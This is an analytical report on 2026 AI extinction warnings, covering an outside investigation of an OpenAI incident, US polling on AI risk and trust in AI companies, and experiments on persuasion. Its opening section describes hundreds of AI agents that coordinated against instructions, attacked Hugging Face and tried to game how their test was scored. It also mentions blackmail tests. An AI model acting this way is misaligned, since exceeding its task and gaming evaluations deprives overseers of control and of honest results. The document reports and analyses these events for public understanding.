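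The most detailed outside account came in August from two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, or running copies of the models, had been exchanging messages although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's first post had described "a combination" of models without indicating this scale.

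Wijk and colleagues also corrected OpenAI's account of the models' motive. OpenAI had said that the models wanted to get the solutions to their test, but the transcripts showed that they were mainly trying to learn how it was scored. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way because of an oversight by the test's designers. Many agents looked for ways to cheat instead, and they expected a grader to read their records and catch them, though OpenAI had not set up such a check.

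This version is less like science fiction, since the agents were trying to pass a test rather than to escape or survive. But it is more worrying in other ways, because hundreds of agents cooperated on an attack that nobody had asked for, and some joined in after writing that it was outside their assigned task. The blackmail tests hadn't shown whether models would behave badly in a situation that nobody had written as a drama. These agents did, although they were still in a test and their task was hacking.

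Wijk and colleagues describe the limits of their investigation at length. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They could not run the internal model that drove most of the attack. The transcripts were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyze them, and they found that its analysis often adopted the agents' perspective without question. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgment calls.

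The agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI had been careless, the quality of its safeguards, and a later intrusion by agents into its own systems. The public depends largely on the company for information on those subjects. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### When outside checking settles a dispute

| Case | Who outside could check | What held up | What was overstated | What remains unchecked |
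|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | anyone with about $50,000, and everyone from November | AI would make fake text cheap | the danger of releasing this model | whether the delay prevented misuse |
| Blackmail tests, 2025 | anyone, using the published code | models from several labs did it | news stories that left out the artificial setup | how often it would happen in real work |
| Espionage report, 2025 | organizations with private agreements | AI can do much of the work of an attack | the lack of human involvement | the 80–90% figure and the link to China |
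| Mythos Preview, 2026 | the UK institute | a large jump in hacking ability | the story that it hacked the NSA | what the restriction prevented |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | the victim, and investigators on OpenAI's terms | AI agents attacked a company without instructions to do so | the claim that it was a stunt | whether OpenAI was careless |

Outside checks worked best on questions about what a model can do, because a tester can run the model again and count the results. The dispute about Mythos's abilities was largely over within weeks. A past event is harder to check when the records are on the lab's own computers, as they were for the espionage campaign. The Hugging Face attack left evidence on someone else's computers too, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret.

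The checks did not consistently favor either side. GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI feared, but the Hugging Face attack was larger than OpenAI first disclosed. The five famous cases are also a biased sample, because an alarming result is unlikely to become famous if the lab never announces it or nobody outside the lab can examine it.

No outside test settled an argument about motives. Altman could accept every number the UK institute published and still think that Anthropic was advertising.

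According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents like these systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. If the company invites the investigator and can edit the report, that is more useful than having no investigator, but the investigator cannot easily answer questions the company would rather leave out.

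## What polls show about belief in the danger and trust in the companies

Most Americans are concerned about the danger from AI, and most distrust the leaders of the companies that warn about it. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on September 30, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Since the two shares add up to 147%, at least 47% of adults must hold both views.

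People can believe in the danger and also distrust the companies, since anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone has a reason to distrust those building it. Polls can show whether people believe the warnings and think those giving them are sincere, but not whether the danger is real.

### Concern since 2023

YouGov has asked Americans several times in online surveys how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) reports that on April 3, 2023, shortly after the open letter calling for a pause, 46% of 20,810 adults were concerned, including 19% who were very concerned. When YouGov put the same question to 1,989 adults on November 20, 43% were concerned. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that concern was down to 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults from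 November 27 to December 3, 2024.

Sampling error could explain much of the first drop, but the later fall of seven points is too large for that. Gallup found a similar decline. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024.

Concern fell after the heads of the three leading labs signed the extinction statement in May 2023. If executives' warnings had a large and lasting effect on the public, concern should have risen, unless something else pushed it down. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time of the April poll, and people may have become less worried as they got used to AI.

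According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Opinion probably didn't change steadily between those dates, because overall concern was so low in late 2024.

### Left and right

Democrats were already more worried than Republicans in March 2026. That month, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, though the question did not specify AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from the same month, found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53%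 of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a September 18–21 poll for The Economist. That 24-point gap is only slightly larger than Quinnipiac's 21-point gap in March.

Democrats and Republicans may have diverged more recently on the speed of AI development. Between May 29 and June 1, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. When the Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked a similar question in late September, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

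If those two polls are comparable, Republicans became less worried about the pace of AI development as the warnings became more prominent. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down is a plausible explanation, but differences in the polls' samples and wording could account for some of the change.

The partisan split is also easy to exaggerate. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico on September 13–15. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

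### What the wording measures

Quinnipiac's 73% is about twice YouGov's 36% from late 2024, but the polls asked different questions, so the gap does not mean that concern doubled. Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" human survival, while YouGov asked about AI that "will cause" the end of the human race, and far more people can agree that something might be a threat. A question worded like Quinnipiac's had already produced a high figure in 2023, when the AI Policy Institute, which favors stricter regulation, reported that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence.

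How polls treat undecided people also matters. In April 2023, 13% of YouGov's respondents were not sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Excluding the unsure raises YouGov's 46% to 53%, which closes only part of the gap with Quinnipiac.

Journalists can also make poll answers sound stronger. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported Quinnipiac's "concerned" as "fear", although nearly half of the 73% counted as concerned were only somewhat concerned.

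People who say they are "concerned" about extinction may be describing how bad it would be rather than how probable, just as a parent can be very concerned about a house fire while thinking one very unlikely. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, polled 2,444 American adults on April 14, 2023, partly to replicate YouGov's survey from eleven days earlier, but it also asked how likely extinction was. It estimated that 22% of adults thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, and 9% within ten. Opinion cannot have changed that much in eleven days, so the questions must account for most of the difference between these results and YouGov's.

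Asking whether something is "likely" also has problems. In 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% said the same of an alien invasion and 70% said it of nuclear weapons. Many people evidently use "somewhat likely" loosely when going through a list of catastrophes. Asking whether extinction is a "realistic" possibility would set a lower bar, since someone can think a 5% chance is realistic without thinking it likely.

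Questions that ask people to choose among threats measure how AI ranks against the others. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 1,128 adult citizens, conducted August 14–16, 2025, that asked them to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Robots or AI were picked by 16%, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 34% for climate change. If a new war led more people to pick nuclear war, the figure for AI could fall even if no one had become less worried about AI.

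This format can even reverse the partisan gap. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick AI (18% to 12%). But 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with only 12% of Republicans, so Democrats had fewer choices left for AI.

| What people said about AI | Pollster | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| concerned that it "could potentially threaten human survival" | Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | 73% |
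| at least a moderate risk that it could destroy humanity | Public First | September 2026 | 63% |
| concerned that it "will cause the end of the human race" | YouGov | April 2023 | 46% |
| at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | YouGov | 2023 | 44% |
| at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 22% |
| among the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov | August 2025 | 16% |
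| at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years | Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 9% |

People can quote the top of this table to argue that the public is terrified, or the bottom to argue the opposite. The labs often give a deadline of about ten years in their extinction warnings, so the 9% figure is the closest match, but it is more than three years old.

Adding a condition to a poll question can raise the share of people who agree. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organized the pause letter, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI very likely to do significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects companies to use such safeguards could agree without being worried.

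Answers about what to do also depend on the options a poll offers. When Public First offered two choices, 48% preferred pausing development because AI is already good enough, and 31% preferred continuing because of the benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would probably settle for a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

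### Belief, priorities and use

Few voters who expect AI to cause human extinction rank it among their top political issues. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken for the magazine The Argument between May 29 and June 3, 2026, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI as a top issue (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

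These numbers imply that only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and gave AI priority. Most of the 6% who gave AI priority must therefore have had other reasons, such as jobs. The title's claim that the remaining 25% "don't care" goes further than the evidence supports. A voter who can name only two issues may choose rent and medical bills because they are due this month, or may doubt that politicians can do anything about AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders, brought up the film "Terminator" but said his biggest worry was losing his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

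Some of the 27% who called extinction likely may also have been thinking about it for the first time, as some AI researchers probably were when they were surveyed.

When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Anyone citing the 73% as support for Hubinger's warning would have to exclude the people who worry mainly about a dictator or terrorist using AI.

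Public worry about AI has not stopped people from using it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of American adults who use AI every day for personal activities rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, while the share who never do fell from 51% to 38%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 67% had used AI at least a few times in the past month, although the public's outlook on AI was negative. Quinnipiac's March poll found that 51% had used AI for research, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time.

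Frequent AI users are more worried. In 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall.

Using AI may make people worry about it more by showing them how powerful it is. But age could explain some of the link between use and worry, because younger people use AI more and also worry about it more. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 21% of adults under 30 picked AI as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 11% of those 65 and over.

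Someone who fully believes the warnings can still reasonably use AI, because one person who stops asking a chatbot for recipes gives up something useful and does almost nothing to prevent extinction. Rising use is therefore not good evidence that people privately dismiss the danger.

### Whether people think the warnings are sincere

Of the 74% who told Quinnipiac they distrust AI executives, 45% had no trust at all. The question does not show why, and respondents might have been thinking of layoffs, data centers or bad advice from a chatbot. Public First asked about the warnings themselves. About half of respondents said AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe what they say, and 26% said the statements were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

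Only a minority of Americans therefore hold the strong version of the hype argument, even though distrust of the companies is common. If Quinnipiac's 74% and Public First's half describe the same public, at least a quarter of adults distrust AI leaders but think their warnings are sincere.

People can also doubt the danger without doubting the executives who warn about it. In the Public First poll, about 37% of adults did not say that there was at least a moderate risk, but only 26% called the warnings marketing. So at least 11% saw little danger or weren't sure about it, but did not call the warnings marketing.

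This evidence is useful, but it comes from one online survey, taken less than a week after Coxon's resignation put a sincere-sounding critic on the front pages. The answer options also left out the weak version of the hype argument, in which sincere warnings are good for business. Public First asked about belief, so the result doesn't show how many people think the executives are sincere but exaggerating. No pollster seems to have asked about exaggeration directly in a national survey.

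Some of the distrust is probably not specific to AI. In 2024 Gallup found that only 16% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in big business, and 27% had that much confidence in large technology companies. In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, before the events of 2026. But the question was about businesses in general, not just AI labs such as OpenAI, so trust in the labs might have moved differently.

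British opinion looks even less favorable to executives. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Only 9% trusted the chief executives of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation, and 60% favored outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. The trust question is unusually relevant because it concerns what executives say about policy rather than how they run their companies. But it didn't separate executives who warn about AI from those who dismiss the danger, so the answers could reflect dislike of both.

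People who distrust the companies mostly want someone else to set limits. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations and thought the administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough.

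But Americans have little confidence in the people who would write the rules. About four in ten told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it. So the public's demand for regulation is poor evidence that people accept the companies' own proposals or would trust a regulator the companies had helped design.

Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reported in March that several chief executives privately feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. It cited an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which only 26% viewed AI positively. The poll cannot show whether the executives' warnings caused the low rating.

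### Before and after September 8

Coxon and Hubinger posted their warnings on September 8, 2026. If the warnings changed public opinion, polls taken afterwards should show different results from earlier polls that asked the same question.

| Pollster | When it interviewed people in 2026 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23 | pace of AI | 63% "too quickly" |
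| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23 | effect on daily life | 55% more harm than good |
| YouGov | May 9–11 | pace of AI | 71% too fast |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | pace of AI | 64% "too fast" |
| Quinnipiac University | published September 30 | effect on daily life | 53% more harm than good |

The question about harm and good is the best comparison because Quinnipiac asked it both times. Quinnipiac published its March results a week after the interviews ended. If it kept to a similar schedule in September, it interviewed people about two weeks after the warnings, when anyone who follows the news had probably heard about them.

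The share who expected more harm than good went from 55% to 53%, and the share who expected more good stayed at 34%. The margin of error in March was 3.3 percentage points, so a real shift of a few points in either direction is possible, but a large one is unlikely. The share expecting more harm had changed more before then, rising from 44% in April 2025 to 55%, so by this measure Americans turned against AI well before Coxon resigned.

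The Quinnipiac result is weaker evidence about belief in extinction than it looks, because the question was about people's day-to-day lives. Someone newly convinced that AI might kill everyone in 2030 could still expect it to help them in daily life until then. Quinnipiac's September question about human survival would be a much better test, but it has no earlier result to compare with.

The share of Americans who say AI is advancing too quickly also looks flat, at 63% in Pew's February poll and 64% in AP-NORC's late September poll. But 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose an answer. Among people who gave Pew an opinion, 75% said "too quickly", so AP-NORC's 64% could be a decline. More likely, people without a firm opinion chose "about right" in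 the AP-NORC poll. Results can vary by eight points even without a warning from a lab insider between polls, as Pew's 63% and YouGov's 71% in May show.

There are some signs that concern has risen. YouGov's headline on its September 18–21 poll describes concerns as increasing quickly, and liberals had become much more worried about extinction than in 2023. But that comparison covers more than three years, in which AI became far more capable and the government changed hands, so it can't show what happened in one week of September.

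Even a clear jump in worry between August and late September would be hard to attribute to the warnings. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and more than a thousand lab employees had asked the government to help slow AI down. On September 16, The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the attack. Quinnipiac introduced its results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Someone who became worried that month may have been reacting to a warning, a break-in or both, and a poll question about only how worried people are can't separate the causes.

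The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults from June 16 to July 19, before OpenAI admitted that its models had carried out the attack. If the center repeats the same questions after the September warnings, the change in answers could help to measure the combined effect of the admission and the warnings, though not how much each contributed.

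## What changes people's minds about AI extinction warnings

Researchers can isolate the effect of a warning better with an experiment than with a poll if they show the warning to randomly chosen people, withhold it from others and compare the two groups' answers. Few studies of extinction warnings do this. Most compare the same people's answers before and after the warning, or change several things at once.

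### Executives' warnings and an actual break-in

Engagious, a firm that runs monthly focus groups of swing voters with Axios (Sago, *Swing Voters Project, August 2025*, 2025), used dial tests to study how people respond when they hear that AI executives are worried. In these tests, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20.

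The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious removed the executives from the script and described how OpenAI's models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect" and says that dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

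It is unclear why the executives failed with conservatives. Musk spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024, so he might have had some influence with them. Conservatives also started out with some concern about AI. *Study Report* (Travis M.), which surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025 about 16 possible problems with AI, found that political leaning did not predict overall concern. By 2026, though, Democrats were warier than Republicans in the polls collected in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026). The conservatives in July may have distrusted these particular executives, disliked arguments from authority, or doubted the danger no matter who described it.

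Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, so the tests cannot separate these explanations. In August it also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that AI is dehumanizing, and acknowledged that the danger sounds like Hollywood. Even if the Hugging Face story caused the whole improvement, the story might have worked just as well with the executives left in. To find out, Engagious would have had to randomly assign people to four scripts, one for each combination of including or omitting the executives and the story.

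Engagious does not disclose how many people took part, how far the dials moved or who paid for the work, so outsiders cannot tell what it means by "sizable". Its main conclusion is that there is a "compelling narrative" for safety rules, which suggests that the work was done for a client who wanted one. The tests are decent evidence that a real event can persuade people who had dismissed a prediction, but poor evidence that executives' warnings put people off.

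Participants in the July groups supported six proposed safety measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners for regulation may not need to convince anyone that extinction is likely.

### Estimates before and after a warning

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that wants the public to know more about existential risks, showed 500 American and Dutch adults one of ten news articles or videos each, with 50 people per item. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after reading or watching their item. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

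The items included a video of Musk's warnings, a CNN clip with the physicist Stephen Hawking, and articles from Salon and Vox, according to *Paper Summary*. One reader noticed that the Hawking clip did especially well and credited Hawking's reputation as a genius who was less divisive than Musk. Another thought the clip worked because the writer James Barrat, who also speaks in it, was so fluent. It's impossible to tell from the data which explanation is right, because the clips also differed in their arguments and style.

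It is also hard to separate persuasion from politeness in a before-and-after study, because someone who has just watched a film about extinction and then sees the same question again can guess which answer the researchers hope for. The problem is worse when researchers ask people directly whether their views changed. In a pilot by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 79% of participants reported being more concerned after about three minutes with educational material.

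In 2024 AI Impacts, which also surveys AI researchers, informally polled Americans on the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". It then showed each person one argument for the danger and asked again. About 500 people took part in the main round. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy that claimed to be about a threat to humanity but said only that AI might contribute a lot to music.

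In that round, 20% of people (about 100) raised their estimate, 15% (about 75) lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. If each person who changed their estimate was equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The real arguments raised the average by only about 1.3 percentage points. Participants rated the decoy the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, and two real arguments did worse than it at raising estimates. Many people were evidently answering carelessly or trying to be agreeable.

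In an earlier, smaller round that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. A warning presented without counterarguments in an experiment may therefore seem more persuasive than the same warning in a newspaper article that also quotes a skeptic such as Yann LeCun.

The argument from expert opinion did worst of all at raising estimates. A likely reason is that it implied experts put the risk at about 5%, while participants had started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. Someone who thinks the risk is 30% can find an expert's 5% reassuring. The same could happen with Hubinger's figure of above 10%, which alarmed journalists but is lower than many members of the public would guess when a researcher asks for a number. (Only about 45 people saw each argument, so the ranking is shaky.)

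### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then talked with him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered beforehand, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 attendees, out of about 180, who completed a survey both before and after the event.

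The average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the shift. Respondents chose among seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range as its value, so the median jumps by 20 points when the middle person moves from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, even if most others keep the same answer.

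Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. People who already know the arguments have less to learn from hearing them again, so we would expect this pattern if the audience was responding to the content. Newcomers may also be more willing to go along with a confident speaker.

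The audience was unusual, since 93% already agreed before Soares spoke that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which makes disaster more likely. The survey had no comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker, who was promoting his own book. The survey shows that a talk can change some interested people's views for at least a few minutes.

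### Randomized readings

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet. It contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times story about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on the blackmail tests. Afterward, the readers had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society. Their answers were about 147,000 times more probable if reading the packet changed opinions than if it did not.

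Participants who read the Doomsday packet also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, but Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, so the change may partly reflect the questions. The questions about humans losing control of AI, which are the closest to an extinction warning, also differed before and after, and the result on them was inconclusive. Participants were randomly assigned to the Doomsday packet or to one of four neutral packets, but Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers.

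Two of the neutral packets described AI in human terms, with phrases such as "how they think", and two avoided such language. This made little or no difference to readers' opinions. If the same is true of warnings, readers respond more to what a model did than to the words used to describe it, and a lab would not gain much by describing its models as scheming or going rogue.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) also tested whether reading a warning changed people's minds, this time with 111 AI professionals. Field randomly gave each person a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the engineer Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but no text had a statistically significant effect. Readers rated Russell's passage highest, but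 each author made a different argument, so the ratings don't show whether readers preferred the author or the argument. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

| Study | People | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 Americans and Dutch | their own earlier answers | average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3% |
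| AI Impacts | about 500 Americans | earlier answers, and a decoy argument | average estimate rose about 1.3 points |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a talk | their own earlier answers | average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |
| Hou and colleagues | 97 Americans | their own earlier answers | worse opinion of AI, no clear change on loss of control |
| Field | 111 AI professionals | readers of an AI article that did not mention extinction | no significant change |

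Hoes and Gilardi, whose much larger experiments included a group that read no headlines, also found a small rise in concern about catastrophe. Together, the studies make it likely that warnings increase concern a little, at least briefly. The largest shifts come from studies with no comparison group. None of the studies in the table checked whether people still felt the same a month later.

### Reasons people give for disagreeing

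Most Americans polled on the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) 2023 extinction statement agreed with it. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers in their own words, then sorted the comments of the 31% who disagreed.

The most common explanation, from 36% of them, was that other problems mattered more, often climate change. Another 23% said that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. About 9% thought that people would stay in control of it, and only 3% mentioned science fiction. Some objected mainly to the comparison with other dangers. "It's not nuclear war bad", one person wrote. That person might still support strict rules for AI, so campaigners may lose potential supporters by comparing AI to dangers as serious as nuclear war.

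None of the eight themes in the analysis concerns the signatories' motives, which is mild evidence that suspicion of the companies did not make people skeptical in 2023. But the statement mentions no company, and people often fail to volunteer an explanation they would pick from a list. When Public First offered "marketing" as an answer in September 2026, 26% chose it. People are also not very good at knowing why they believe things, so the reasons they give may not be the real ones.

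### Concern and action

People can be persuaded that AI might kill everyone without doing anything about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction messages are a bad way to mobilize the public. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure for AI safety. They take the danger seriously, so they have no obvious reason to understate how well messages about it work.

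A survey in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling as reasons to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about extinction came last overall, behind messages about inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

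This method ranks messages well but doesn't measure how well any of them works. Suppose a message about jobs would get 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would get 10. The extinction message would lose most comparisons but be nearly as useful. Participants in the test didn't have to sign anything. Each theme also had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence can greatly lower a theme's average, as a line about AI as a therapist did for mental health.

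Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The last seems the most convincing, and it fits the Engagious results, where the example of a break-in at a real company persuaded people after a general prediction had failed to. The claim about death is weaker because it relies on "terror management theory", which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing beliefs. About twenty labs repeated a classic experiment behind the theory in a project published in 2022 and found little or no effect.

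The paper also predates the warnings of September 2026. It cites the small number of internet searches for "AI extinction" as a sign that the message does not catch on, but Coxon's thread later drew more than 100 million views. Those views don't show that the thread led to political action. Protesters gathered outside an OpenAI conference three weeks after the thread, but they had many other possible reasons to protest.

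### The speaker's motive

People often ask themselves why a speaker is making a claim, and they tend to discount it if they can find a reason other than its truth, such as money. In a 1951 experiment, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles but varied the supposed source. They told some students that an article on whether atomic submarines were feasible was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and told others that it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across four topics, trusted sources changed roughly three times as many minds as distrusted ones.

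Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. The students apparently remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. Later researchers found this delayed effect only under some conditions. If the effect applies to AI warnings, a person who dismisses an executive's warning as marketing may half-believe it two months later.

People tend to discount an argument less when it goes against the speaker's own interest. In 1966 Elaine Walster and colleagues had students read arguments about how much power courts should have, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued that courts should have less power, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued that they should have more.

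People who think fear drives customers away will treat an executive's extinction warning as an admission, while those who accept the hype argument will treat the same warning as an advertisement. Critics who convince people that the warnings are marketing therefore probably make those people less likely to respond to the next one, whether or not it is true. A warning from a former employee who gave up equity is harder to dismiss as marketing, which may partly explain why Coxon attracted so much attention.

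Greater public trust would not necessarily help the labs spread alarm. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), an analysis of an American survey, found that people who trusted private companies more were less likely to support slowing AI down. They may assume that a company they trust will deal with the danger. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that someone could believe Amodei's warning and still feel reassured because it came from him.

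### Experiments that change the messenger

No published experiment appears to have randomly attributed the same extinction warning to an executive, a former employee or an academic. The nearest evidence concerns AI's effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly gave 2,142 Americans no message, a positive message or a negative message, and attributed the messages to a scientist or a journalist.

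The content of the message had a large effect on people's views, and who delivered it made almost no difference. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative message lowered people's view of AI's environmental effect by about 28 points when it came from a scientist and 30 when it came from a journalist. The messenger clearly affected only one of the many outcomes, people's preference for a refrigerator with AI. Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on home heating that also found an effect of the message but not of the messenger.

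These results cast doubt on whether a better spokesperson would greatly change the public's response. But neither a scientist nor a journalist obviously profits from criticizing AI's use of electricity, so the experiment did not test suspicion of a financial motive. The risk of extinction is also much harder to judge than an electricity bill, and people usually rely more on the source when they can't assess the argument.

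In another survey, Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed American voters statements about AI by well-known people without naming the speakers. When shown a passage by Altman about the benefits of AI for science, 38% agreed and 18% disagreed. None of the statements was about extinction, and no respondents saw the speakers' names. If Toscano and Stone had shown Altman's name to a random half of the sample, they could have measured how his name affected agreement.

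### Whether repeated warnings breed disbelief

The writer Ioan Marc Jones argued in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (October 2026) that technology executives had raised so many false alarms that the public no longer knew what to believe. He thinks this makes it harder to deal with dangers he considers real, such as AI that helps to build biological weapons. He offers no data, but a few people clearly do reason this way. One respondent told Rethink Priorities about writing a school or college paper in 1984 on how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later".

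Weather warnings provide better evidence. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. In a 2015 experiment, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn gave people advice on whether to treat roads against ice and had them decide. More false alarms made people follow the advice less, but the effect was small. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than slightly reducing false alarms did.

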